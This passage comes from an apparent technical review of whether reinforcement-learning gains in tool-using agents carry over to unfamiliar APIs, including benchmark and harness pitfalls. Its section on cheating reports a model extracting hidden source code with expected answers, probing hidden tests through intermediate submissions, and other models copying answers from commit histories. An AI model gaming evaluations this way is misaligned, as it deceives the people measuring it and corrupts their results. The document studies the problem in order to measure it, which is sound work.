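The improvement with very similar tools is more surprising. Gao and colleagues take it as a sign that trying tools out also prevents overfitting to the demonstrations. An agent that has learned a similar tool may be more likely to miss a changed argument.

Fang and colleagues also found that the kind of exploratory calls an agent makes matters more than the number. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label every call on tasks with new apps. It labeled an exploratory call useful if the call revealed something new and relevant, and unproductive otherwise.

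| Calls per task | GRPO | Rewards for matching reference calls | ToolCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 31.6 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| Useful trials | 10.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Unproductive trials | 12.8 | Not given | 4.1 |

In the gift-wrapping task, the agent had to buy the earphones with the cheaper of two wrapping options. The GRPO agent found the right option but spent 16 of its 35 calls on unrelated or repeated queries and never checked out. The agent trained to match reference calls stopped after 15 calls without trying to place the order. ToolCompass also made several mistakes, but it responded sensibly to each error message and completed the purchase.

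Outside a simulator, trial calls can do harm if the function sends email or issues refunds, though testing a search function is harmless. Gao and colleagues recommend a sandbox or strict safeguards for tools that change data. ToolMaster also makes more calls on its in-domain test than the untrained model, 5.8 per task compared with 2.7.

### Why do APIs give better results than simulators?

The findings here differ less from those in the last section than the number of positive results suggests. Du and colleagues found an average gain of 4.9 points across five models and three customer-service benchmarks. Xi and colleagues found average gains of 3.3 and 3.4 points when agents moved between simulators. These gains conflict more with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found mostly losses.

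A shared calling format may explain part of it. API benchmarks generally give the agent named functions with descriptions and arguments, while simulators have their own commands, such as "go to fridge 1". Learning to read a definition and write a valid call should help with almost any API, and ToolMaster's reduction in failed executions fits this. But the format can't explain everything, because the ToolSearcher model raised AppWorld task success by 20 points or more by choosing better tools, without ever calling the functions itself. Training on CodeGym's functions also raised all five models' scores by 2 to 14 points in ALFWorld, which uses household commands. The ALFWorld test had only 50 tasks, each attempted five times.

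Transfer between APIs may also be easier because apps have similar functions. Nearly every business API lets the agent search, list, create and update records, whereas little in a box puzzle corresponds to heating an apple. This explanation fits the transfer from Corecraft to τ²-bench Retail better than it fits CodeGym's results, because looking up a position in a list has little in common with handling a refund. After reading the CodeGym agents' attempts, Du and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to plan further ahead. The variety of training environments may matter too, since CodeGym has thousands while Liu and colleagues trained in one at a time, although Corecraft's agents transferred after training on a single company.

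Selective publication may also make the results look better. All five studies introduced a method or environment and reported that it worked. By contrast, Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues set out to measure transfer, so a small gain or a loss was just as publishable. The new studies' results for competing methods give some idea of how large this effect could be. Gao and colleagues and Dai and colleagues report six results for their own methods on unfamiliar APIs, all above the untrained model's. Of their 14 results for other RL methods, eight are above the untrained model's and six are below. On TMDB, one competing method lowered the 7B model's score from 69% to 56%.

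Several of those six losses are only a point or two, and researchers may tune competing methods less carefully than their own. Even so, an existing RL recipe is more comparable to the competing methods, so a team that applies one is likely, but far from guaranteed, to see a gain on unfamiliar APIs.

A tester could check the format explanation by giving one trained agent the same unfamiliar API in two forms, as function definitions and as text commands like ALFWorld's. If the gain disappears with the text commands, the format was responsible. To check the function explanation, the tester could keep the format constant and compare APIs with familiar and unfamiliar functions.

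## Testing whether more tools in training help or hurt

Corecraft's agent improved on unfamiliar APIs after training in a single environment, but that doesn't show whether more variety would help. A common claim is that adding tools to the training set typically makes an agent worse in new environments. This is hard to check because "more tools" can mean four things, and most experiments change several of them at once.

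### Four meanings of "more tools"

| What increases | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tools across the training set | 556 tools instead of 139 | Number and length of tasks, tools listed per prompt |
| Tools listed in each prompt | 40 tools listed for a task that needs four | The tasks and the full set of tools |
| Tools needed per task | Eight calls to reach the answer instead of two | The full set of tools, tools listed per prompt, total training tokens |
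| Environments | 85 simulated services instead of 50 | Number of tasks and, if possible, the full set of tools |

The first three can vary independently. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) trained agents on a collection of 556 tools called RandomWorld. Each prompt listed the tools the task required and about as many irrelevant ones. Tasks took two to eight calls, so an agent saw at most about 16 tools at a time. Shrinking the collection to a quarter of its size reduces the number of distinct tools but doesn't change how many tools a prompt lists or how many calls a task takes.

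A tester can vary the length of the tool list alone by adding irrelevant tools that other training tasks already use, which leaves the number of distinct tools unchanged. The tester can vary the number of tools used per task by itself by building longer chains of calls from the same collection of tools.

Environments are the hardest to separate from tools because each one usually comes with its own. Two collections described below, EnvFactory and Agent-World, average about ten tools per environment. A new environment also adds a new database and often a new subject, so if scores rise, the new tools may not be the reason. One way to separate the two is to keep every environment but hide half of its tools, replacing the tasks that need the hidden tools.

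### Why a fixed budget spreads practice thinly

Suppose a team can run 8,000 attempts and uses GRPO with eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and every task needs four tools. Each tool appears in about 200 tasks if the training set has 20 tools, but in only about ten if it has 400.

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model initially succeeds in 5% of attempts at tasks that need a tool that is awkward to use, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The small set would then yield roughly 67 useful groups for this tool, and the large set only three. The team could give every tool 200 tasks in both sets, but the model trained on the large set would then get 20 times as much training, which might explain any improvement.

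The effect of having fewer training tasks per tool depends on the test. An agent tested on its training tools benefits from knowing their quirks, and ten tasks per tool may be too few to learn them. An agent tested on new tools benefits from general habits, such as reading a tool's description before calling it. It can practise this habit in all 1,000 tasks with either tool set, but with only 20 tools it might never need the habit, because it sees the same tools so often. A large set could therefore lower in-domain scores and raise OOD scores at the same budget, so the tester should measure both.

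Training runs with the same number of tasks can still use different amounts of compute. If a tool definition takes 100 tokens, listing 50 extra tools adds 5,000 tokens to every prompt. Longer tasks also produce longer attempts. The tester can reduce the number of tasks until the compute matches, or report one comparison with equal tasks and another with equal compute. Drawing several small toolsets at random from the large one also helps, since a single small set might happen to resemble the test tools.

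### The evidence for harm in RandomWorld

Sullivan and colleagues came close to this design. GPT-4o wrote names and descriptions for 550 of their tools, each with specified input and output types, such as a film title or a price. The other six were handwritten calculator tools. A generated tool returns a random value of the right type, and returns the same value if the agent repeats the call. The agent therefore can't answer from memory and has to chain the calls correctly.

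Two runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,000 tasks, one with all the tools and the other with a quarter of them. Two more runs used a quarter of the tasks. Each run went through its tasks once, so the runs with fewer tasks also got less training.

The agents then took three tests. The first has 276 tasks built from 75 RandomWorld tools that were absent from training. The second, ToolQA, has 800 easy and 730 hard questions, which agents answer with 12 tools such as a database search and a Python interpreter. The third, NESTFUL, has 1,861 mathematics and coding tasks and more than 4,000 functions, and the agent has to write the whole sequence of calls without seeing any results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

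| Tools / tasks in training | New RandomWorld tools | ToolQA, easy | ToolQA, hard | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9 | 25.8 | 1.1 | 28 |
| All / all | 53.6 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 30 |
| Quarter / all | 52.9 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 30 |
| All / quarter | 34.8 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 29 |
| Quarter / quarter | 29.7 | 24.6 | 5.9 | 29 |

The hard ToolQA questions show a sign that training on more tools hurts. With all 12,000 training tasks, the agent trained on fewer tools scored 7.3% and the one trained on more scored 6.3%. Sullivan and colleagues describe this as a 15% improvement, but it amounts to about seven more correct answers out of 730. The margin of error on this one-point difference is 2.6 points, or 1.8 if the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5.

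They suggest that training on a wide range of tools may not help on ToolQA because it has only 12 tools. But training on fewer tools lowered the score on ToolQA's easy questions, which come with the same 12 tools. The agents trained on all 556 tools also hadn't become used to longer lists, since every agent trained with similar prompts. And even if variety didn't help on ToolQA, that wouldn't explain why it did harm.

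On new RandomWorld tools, agents trained with a wider variety of tools scored higher, by 0.7 points with all the training tasks and 5.1 points with a quarter of them. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the number of tools seems to matter more when there are fewer training tasks. But 5.1 points is only 14 test tasks, and the margin of error is about 8 points, or between 5 and 6 assuming the same correlation of 0.5.

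These scores also give a rough indication of whether thin practice hurts. If task lengths are spread evenly between two and eight calls, the reference solutions use each tool this often on average:

| Tools / tasks in training | Uses per tool | Score with new RandomWorld tools |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter / all | 432 | 52.9% |
| All / all | 108 | 53.6% |
| Quarter / quarter | 108 | 29.7% |
| All / quarter | 27 | 34.8% |

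The scores of the two agents with 108 uses per tool differ by 24 points, so total training mattered far more than practice with each tool. Adding tools until each had a quarter as many uses didn't lower the score at either training budget.

### When the new tool is hard to call

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) report a larger loss, but it comes from replacing a familiar tool, not from adding more tools. They used PPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on four kinds of long task: shopping over several sessions, repairing software, research with a search engine, and developing machine-learning models. These tasks can outgrow the model's context, so the harness periodically clears the history and the agent has to rely on notes saved in files. The agent edits files with ordinary shell commands in the main version, but in a variant it must make every edit through `apply_patch`,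 a tool with its own format.

| Test tasks | Shell commands | `apply_patch` |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 97.1% | 90.6% |
| Software repair | 26.6% | 20.3% |
| Research | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Machine learning | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| Average | 54.4% | 48.6% |

After training with `apply_patch`, the software that extracts the agent's actions still couldn't read 11.7% of its responses. With shell commands, it couldn't read 0.61% of responses over the whole training run.

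The 5.8-point drop in the average is less certain than the parsing problem. Luo and colleagues trained the main version five times and found a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the variant's results vary as much, two single runs would differ by at least 5.8 points about one time in six by chance alone. However, all four scores fell, and a bad seed is unlikely to explain so many unreadable responses.

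The test tasks came from the same four environments as the training tasks, so this result is in-domain. It shows that an unfamiliar call format can hurt performance even after 200 training updates, but provides no evidence about whether training on many tools harms transfer.

Another of their comparisons, which comes closer to adding tools, uses AgeMem, an earlier memory system that gives the agent six dedicated tools for storing, retrieving and summarising information. With the same training budget and rewards, an agent with these tools averaged only 25.3%. During training, it tried to use them in 53 of about 262,000 responses. The software couldn't read the call in 49 of those, and only one call ran, so RL had almost no successful calls to reinforce.

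On the research tasks, this agent scored 28.1%, below the 36.7% of the untrained model with file-based memory. It was supposed to shorten its history with one of the six tools, but in 33 of the 128 test tasks it didn't do so in time and the harness ended the attempt. AgeMem's original training recipe, which rewards good use of the tools as well as success on the task, raised the research score to 47.7% and the average to 38.7%. Much of the harm therefore came from how the agent learned to use the tools rather than simply from having them.

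Unfamiliar names were probably not the main obstacle. When Luo and colleagues gave the documented shell tool a meaningless name, the untrained model was almost as likely to write the right commands as before. A team adding tools to an RL run can easily check for this problem by counting how often the starting model makes a valid call to each one. Tools that the model almost never calls correctly need some SFT examples or a simpler format before RL can improve their use.

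### More apps at a fixed number of tasks

The largest experiment on tool variety found that it becomes more valuable as the number of training tasks grows. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, on different selections of SynthAPI tasks. The full collection has 64 simulated apps with 10,472 API functions. They varied four quantities:

- A, the number of apps
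- T, the number of tasks written for each app
- S, the number of different starting databases for each task
- D, the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task

The total number of training tasks is N = A × T × S. The models are compared by their average score on AppWorld and on four new SynthAPI apps, with each benchmark rescaled so that 0 is the untrained model's score and 1 is the best score of any trained model.

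With 9 billion parameters and a budget of 64 to 512 tasks, models trained on only eight apps did best. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly better. The other model sizes showed the same pattern. Szot and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for the expected score:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. The first factor is an upper limit that rises with the variety and amount of data. The second is the fraction of that limit the model reaches, which depends on the number of tasks per app.

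For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted constants are c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With S = 1 and D = 2, as in the comparison of apps, the formula predicts these scores:

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 (64 tasks per app) | 0.52 (8 per app) |
| 1,024 | 0.62 (128 per app) | 0.61 (16 per app) |
| 2,048 | 0.64 (256 per app) | 0.67 (32 per app) |
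| 4,096 | 0.65 (512 per app) | 0.72 (64 per app) |

The ceiling is 0.67 with eight apps and 0.80 with 64. The model trained on eight apps is already close to its ceiling at 512 tasks, and by 4,096 it has almost nothing left to gain from more tasks. The model trained on 64 apps has reached only 65% of its ceiling at 512 tasks and 90% at 4,096.

Even 4,096 demonstrations contain only about three calls per function across the 64 apps, since the median demonstration calls eight functions. The model is unlikely to have mastered most of these functions from so little practice, which suggests that it learned something more general about using an API.

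The formula also predicted the results of larger training runs well. When Szot and colleagues fitted it to the three quarters of runs that used the least compute, its predictions for the remaining runs were off by an average of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. A formula based only on the total number of tasks was off by 0.17.

They also found the reversal in data from a different pipeline, SimSAT, which covers 50 apps. With up to 512 tasks, training on 32 apps was generally worse than training on 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks it was better than training on 16.

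The formula doesn't isolate the effect of tools. It contains A, S and D only as a product, so doubling the number of apps raises the ceiling as much as doubling the number of databases per task or the amount of data in each. Each new app also brings a new database structure and new subject matter. The fitted constants are also hard to interpret individually, since ν is 0.05 for the largest model and 20 for the smallest.

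### How much the better mix is worth

Szot and colleagues compared two ways of allocating a budget of 32,768 tasks. One used 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each. The other used 64 apps with 128 tasks each, four databases per task and more irrelevant data. The table shows success rates in percent for models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. ASTRA-Bench tests a personal assistant with 27 functions across six apps.

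| Benchmark | Untrained: 4B / 9B / 27B | 32 apps | 64 apps and more varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder test set | 14.7 / 26.4 / 61.5 | 38.4 / 53.0 / 73.8 | 45.0 / 56.2 / 74.1 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4 / 71.8 / 80.2 | 71.1 / 74.2 / 77.3 | 72.3 / 75.5 / 79.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.3 / 39.3 / 54.4 | 44.9 / 47.5 / 59.6 | 48.8 / 49.9 / 61.5 |

The more varied mix was better in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. The smallest model benefited most on AppWorld and BFCL. On ASTRA-Bench, training lowered the largest model's score with both mixes, but by less with the varied one. The number of apps, the number of databases and the amount of irrelevant data all changed together, so the extra tools may account for only part of these differences.

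### Would the same happen with RL?

All 849 models were trained with SFT, because running RL for every setting would have been too expensive. The choice matters most when there are few training tasks. SFT provides a successful demonstration for every task, so the model can learn something even from an app with only eight tasks. In RL, the model has to complete a task by itself before it can learn from it.

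On the four new SynthAPI apps, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, the 9-billion model in 1.5% and the 27-billion model in 20%. If all tasks were equally hard, a GRPO group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 2%, 11% and 83% of the time, respectively. The smallest model would learn almost nothing from most tasks, and with eight tasks per app, an app would often produce no useful group. RL without an SFT stage might therefore need far more than 4,096 tasks before training on 64 apps becomes the better choice, at least for small models.

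Variety might instead help sooner, because with few apps GRPO has more opportunity to reinforce habits that work in only one of them. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the SFT results don't show which is stronger.

### More environments

Two other projects did use RL, and both report higher scores with more environments. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments, each a simulated service, with 842 tools in total, in areas including commerce, finance and travel. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with SFT and then GRPO, on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on all 85. Multi-turn scores on BFCL rose with each increase in the number of environments for all three model sizes.

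Xu and colleagues infer diminishing returns because the gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. The first step adds 25 environments and the second only ten, so the first gain would be two and a half times the second even if every environment helped equally. They would need to compare the gain per environment. They also don't describe keeping the number of tasks constant, and a selection with fewer environments would normally contain fewer tasks. The rise could come from more tools, more subjects or simply more training.

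SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models. With all 85 environments, the 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score rose from 33.5% to 44.3% after SFT and to 48.5% after RL. When Xu and colleagues tried RL without SFT, the same model reached 41.4% on BFCL, but its τ²-bench score fell slightly, from 25.3% to 24.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 3 points on BFCL and lost 3 on τ²-bench. They didn't repeat the RL-only training with fewer environments, so it isn't clear whether having more environments made the τ²-bench losses larger or smaller.

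Comparing collections shows that the number of environments alone is a poor predictor. Xu and colleagues tested published models from two other projects, EnvScaler and Agent World Model, that started from the same untrained models. Each cell lists the multi-turn BFCL score, followed by the τ²-bench average.

| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
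| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5 / 25.3 | 41.3 / 32.3 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 / 30.1 | 49.0 / 33.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 / 29.3 | 51.9 / 34.3 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 / 22.4 | 42.3 / 28.4 |

The collection with the most environments produced the smallest gains on BFCL and lowered scores on τ²-bench. Training on good tasks in 85 environments can therefore help more than training on other tasks in 526. The tasks and training methods also differed, so these results don't show that adding environments is harmful.

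*Agent-World* (2026), an unrelated project with a similar name, used many more environments (1,978) and tools (19,822). Its developers used an agent to collect real data from the web for each environment's database, then wrote tools to query or change that data. The paper reports that average performance on parts of BFCL, τ²-bench and MCP-Mark rises with the number of environments. MCP-Mark tests how well agents work with services such as GitHub and Notion.

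Here too, RL was the smaller part of the training. The models first learned from 40,000 demonstrations and then trained with RL on 5,000 tasks, an average of about 20 demonstrations and two or three RL tasks per environment. The result is encouraging for a team that can run both stages. But because the numbers of tools, databases and subjects all rise together, we can't tell from it how much the tools contribute.

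### Do added tools typically hurt?

| What changed | Test | Change with more tools |
|---|---|---|
| RL, 139 to 556 tools, 12,000 tasks | New RandomWorld tools | +0.7 points |
| Same | ToolQA, easy / hard | +1.2 / −1.0 |
| Same | NESTFUL | 0 |
| RL, 139 to 556 tools, 3,000 tasks | New RandomWorld tools | +5.1 points |
| Same | ToolQA, easy / hard | +0.4 / −0.3 |
| Same | NESTFUL | 0 |
| SFT, 8 to 64 apps, 512 tasks | AppWorld and new SynthAPI apps | −0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, by the fitted formula |
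| SFT, 8 to 64 apps, 4,096 tasks | Same | +0.07 on the same scale |
| SFT, 32 to 64 apps and more varied data, 32,768 tasks | AppWorld, ASTRA-Bench and BFCL | +0.3 to +6.6 points |
| SFT and RL, 50 to 85 environments, tasks not held constant | BFCL, multi-turn | Higher for all three model sizes |

These results don't support the claim. Of the eight RL comparisons with a fixed number of tasks, training with more tools did better in four, training with fewer did better in two, and two showed no difference. Every difference is within its margin of error. The clearest case of harm is SFT with few tasks, where spreading 512 tasks over 64 apps leaves too few for each app. With a few thousand tasks, using that many apps helps.

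The evidence doesn't support a typical figure for how much adding tools in training helps or hurts. The 15% figure from ToolQA is the easiest to misuse because it is a relative change on a score of about 6%.

RandomWorld also tests only a small amount of variety, since its full set has 556 tools and an average selection of eight SynthAPI apps has roughly 1,300 functions. Neither experiment varied the number of tools listed in each prompt or needed for each task. Bai and colleagues lengthened the list but also changed the tool names. Zhou and colleagues used deliberately confusable tools, which are a much harsher condition than a long list of clearly different ones.

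An RL experiment that tests every combination of two toolset sizes and two task budgets would fill the largest gap. With five seeds per condition, it would take 20 runs. Luo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 19.6 hours to train on eight GPUs. At that rate, the experiment would need about 3,100 GPU-hours, compared with more than 130,000 for 849 runs. If results vary across seeds as much as theirs did, comparing five runs with five others would give a margin of error of about 4 points, which is enough to detect a large benefit or loss. Measuring a difference to within one point, the size of the effect on hard ToolQA questions, would take about 65 seeds per condition.

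## Errors that make transfer look better or worse than it is

Running 65 seeds per condition would reduce the noise in a one-point difference but wouldn't correct an error that affects every run. For example, if the software around an agent can't parse some of the base model's tool calls, it will fail on them with every seed. Such an error distorts measured transfer when it affects the base model more than the trained one, or the training environment more than the test environment.

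### Gains from learning the call format

An agent's gains from RL can carry over fully to a new environment even if it is no better at planning or choosing tools. Suppose a base model would solve half of a set of six-step tasks if the software could read all its calls. The software can read only 95% of them, and one unreadable call makes the task fail. All six calls are readable in 74% of attempts, so the model scores 37%. RL raises the share of readable calls to 99.5% and teaches the model nothing else, and its score rises to 49%. In a new environment with equally hard tasks and the same call format, the score rises by the same 12 points, so carry-over is 100%.

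The evidence that learning an answer format can look like transfer comes mainly from mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short RL runs to formatting and finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of an out-of-domain gain comes from the software that extracts the answer. It cites a study in which accuracy rose far more when only correct answers in the trained format counted than when correct answers in any format counted.

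In an agent's logs, the typical sign is that unreadable tool calls fall sharply while the success rate barely changes among attempts whose calls were all readable. To check, a tester can repair the parser so that it accepts harmless variations, or add an example of a valid call to the prompt. Both models should get the same parser and prompt. For mathematics, re-scoring the saved answers is enough, but an agent has to attempt the tasks again because an unreadable call changes everything that follows it.

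A stricter check is to train a control model with a reward for correct format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) did this to test its own RL method. For one model, the format reward raised the score on one benchmark from 17.9% to 24.0% but added at most 1.3 points on the other four. The paper's method usually, but not always, did better than the format reward.

A base model can also fail because it reaches its token limit before it finishes. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore samples the base model eight times per problem and counts a gain as new knowledge only if all eight attempts finish and are wrong. This is a demanding standard. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a model got right only after RL, and the base model solved all of them within 64 tries. But the base model's success rate per try was only 23.5%,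 so RL still helps a user who needs the right answer on the first try.

### Tools the model knew before training

Luo and colleagues measured how well their model knew different tools from pretraining. Before training it further, they calculated the probability it assigned to the text of various calls. For file commands, the average probability per token was between 30% and 93%, depending on the operation. Calls to the six dedicated memory tools were less probable for every comparable operation. Giving the shell tool a meaningless name barely changed these probabilities, so renaming a public API doesn't make it new to a model.

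If the base model already knows the test tool, transfer can look better or worse than it is. It can look better because RL may bring out the model's knowledge of a public API, and the model would have no such knowledge of a company's private API. It can look worse because the base model may already use the public API so well that RL has little to add. A quick test for prior knowledge is to hide the tool's description and arguments and see whether the base model can still write valid calls.

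The more thorough check compares the training gain on the public API with the gain on newly generated tools that do similar jobs. *SynthTools* (2025) has language models invent the tools and simulate their responses, then tests each tool with a range of calls. These tools can't have appeared in the training data, though they may resemble tools that did.

The model may also be able to answer the test questions without tools. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, gave their base models five attempts at each question without tools, and treated a question as needing a tool only if all five failed. By this measure, their 7-billion-parameter model needed a tool for 93% of the questions in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions, 57% in 2WikiMQA, a similar set, and only 3% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An agent could improve on GSM8K without learning anything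 about tools, so a tool-transfer test should report results separately for the questions that need them.

Public coding tasks can also be contaminated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, as increasingly contaminated.

### When the base model scores close to zero

If a model solves only 1% of the tasks in a new environment before RL, its score there can fall by at most one percentage point. If it still solves 1% after RL, a paper might report that training did no harm elsewhere, but the test could hardly have shown any. A student study of BabyAI's action lists had this problem in ALFWorld.

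Scores near zero also make small gains look important. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, Luo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.0% to 4.5% after training, the same score as an untrained model with 35 billion parameters. All the scores they report there are multiples of about 4.5%, which fits a set of 22 competitions, so each model probably won a medal in one competition.

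A model can also score zero on tasks it nearly completes. Surge AI, the company behind Corecraft, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on office tasks and tested it on Toolathlon, where its success rate in the Office category rose from 0.0% to 16.5%. Surge AI found that the base model often failed tasks of this kind because it never wrote the final file. In a library task from the held-out training data, for example, the base model collected the right evidence from the reports and then stopped. On such a task, learning to write the final file can turn a failure into a success even if the agent's other skills stay the same.

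Partial credit is the easiest remedy. When Surge AI rewarded the share of criteria met instead of complete success, the model earned some reward within four attempts on 82.7% of training tasks, up from 16.8%. A tester can use the same kind of score to see whether an agent got worse at tasks it never completed. Adding easier tasks also works, as long as the base model solves enough of them to reveal a loss.

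### A harness effect that looks like ability

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories.

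| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games were the same in both tests, so the gap shows that Astra's score is sensitive to the harness, not that its training failed to transfer. The 99.9% figure also doesn't measure how much of a training gain carried over, because ARC Prize had no pre-RL version of Astra to compare it with.

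OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. Enabling both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the explanation is plausible because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning will do worse without it.

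A study can understate transfer by testing the agent in-domain with its training harness and then switching to the new benchmark's harness. The training gain may shrink because the new harness lacks the memory that the training harness provided, even if the agent could have handled the new tools. The remedy is to run the base and trained models under both harnesses in the new environment. If the gain returns under the training harness, the change of harness caused the loss.

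Comparisons between models can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol scored 7.8% under the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

### Success checks that reject good work or accept bad work

In SWE-bench Pro, models change real software projects, and hidden tests check the results. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken, while a review with five software engineers per task found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by a forum author, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks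 are unsolvable.

Some of the hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, such as a particular class name, so they reject good solutions. Others check so little that incomplete work passes. The highest pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

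Checks that reject correct answers and checks that accept incomplete work can both distort carry-over, which is the gain in the new environment divided by the gain in the training environment. Suppose RL adds 30 points in a training environment with reliable checks, and would add 30 points in the new environment if its checks were reliable too. If the checks on 30% of the new tasks reject every answer, the measured gain there is only 21 points and carry-over is 70% instead of 100%. If the training checks are weak, RL rewards incomplete work that passes them. Part of the training gain then comes from a habit that scores nothing under better checks, so carry-over looks low even if the agent's real skills transferred completely.

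A faulty check often fails strong models for the same odd reason, or passes a run whose final state is visibly wrong. Testers can try each check on correct solutions other than the reference program, and on some incomplete ones. It also helps to have people read a sample of passes and failures from every cell without knowing which model produced them. Researchers tend to read only the failures, which would miss checks that are too easy to pass.

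### Cheating in one environment but not the other

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
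|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts is not a neutral choice, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

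For an RL agent, cheating is most likely to distort the in-domain score, because training reinforces any exploit that earns reward. In the earlier example, RL raised the in-domain score from 40% to 70%. Suppose 15 of those 70 points came from reading a file that contained the answers, and the agent gained 12 points in a new environment without such a file. Carry-over is 40% (12/30) if the cheating counts as success and 80% (12/15) if it counts as failure. A leak in the new environment would instead make transfer look better than it is.

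Models can also cheat by looking up an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied answers from the projects' commit histories.

Unusually short attempts, and solutions to tasks that should be impossible, are warning signs that an agent may have cheated. The tester should put answers and hidden tests where the agent can't reach them, then search the logs of both models in every cell for attempts to find them. METR believes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rules about forbidden strategies should be worded identically in every cell. If some cheating remains, the tester should report the carry-over under all three treatments to show how much the result depends on which one is used.

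### Simulated tools and model judges

Connecting an agent to real services is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often have a language model imitate the services. A model given only the documentation may get a service's rules wrong. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) measured this with 50 recorded calls to Lark, an office platform, of which the real server had accepted 25 and rejected 25.

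| Simulator | Accepted calls that Lark rejected | Rejected calls that Lark accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written from documentation alone | 8 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Written from recorded calls as well | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Wang and colleagues gave the simulator the same data the real server had before each call, so missing records didn't cause the errors. The test covers only 14 tools from one service, but it confirms that a simulator can be too strict as well as too lenient.

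Models also make mistakes simulating a tool when they can read its code. For *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026, a different group from the Liu and colleagues cited earlier) gave seven leading models a tool's code, the current data and a call, and asked for the tool's response and the updated data. On calls that changed the data, the models got all the changes right only 10% to 23% of the time. Five of them still produced exactly the right response message in 64% to 82% of cases. An agent could therefore read that an order had gone through when the simulated database was wrong. The scoring is strict, since one wrong timestamp counts as a failure and models can't predict some timestamps without running the code.

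Some of the rejections were based on made-up problems. In one case, the call added three wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, although 38.75 is a valid latitude. A fourth rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart.

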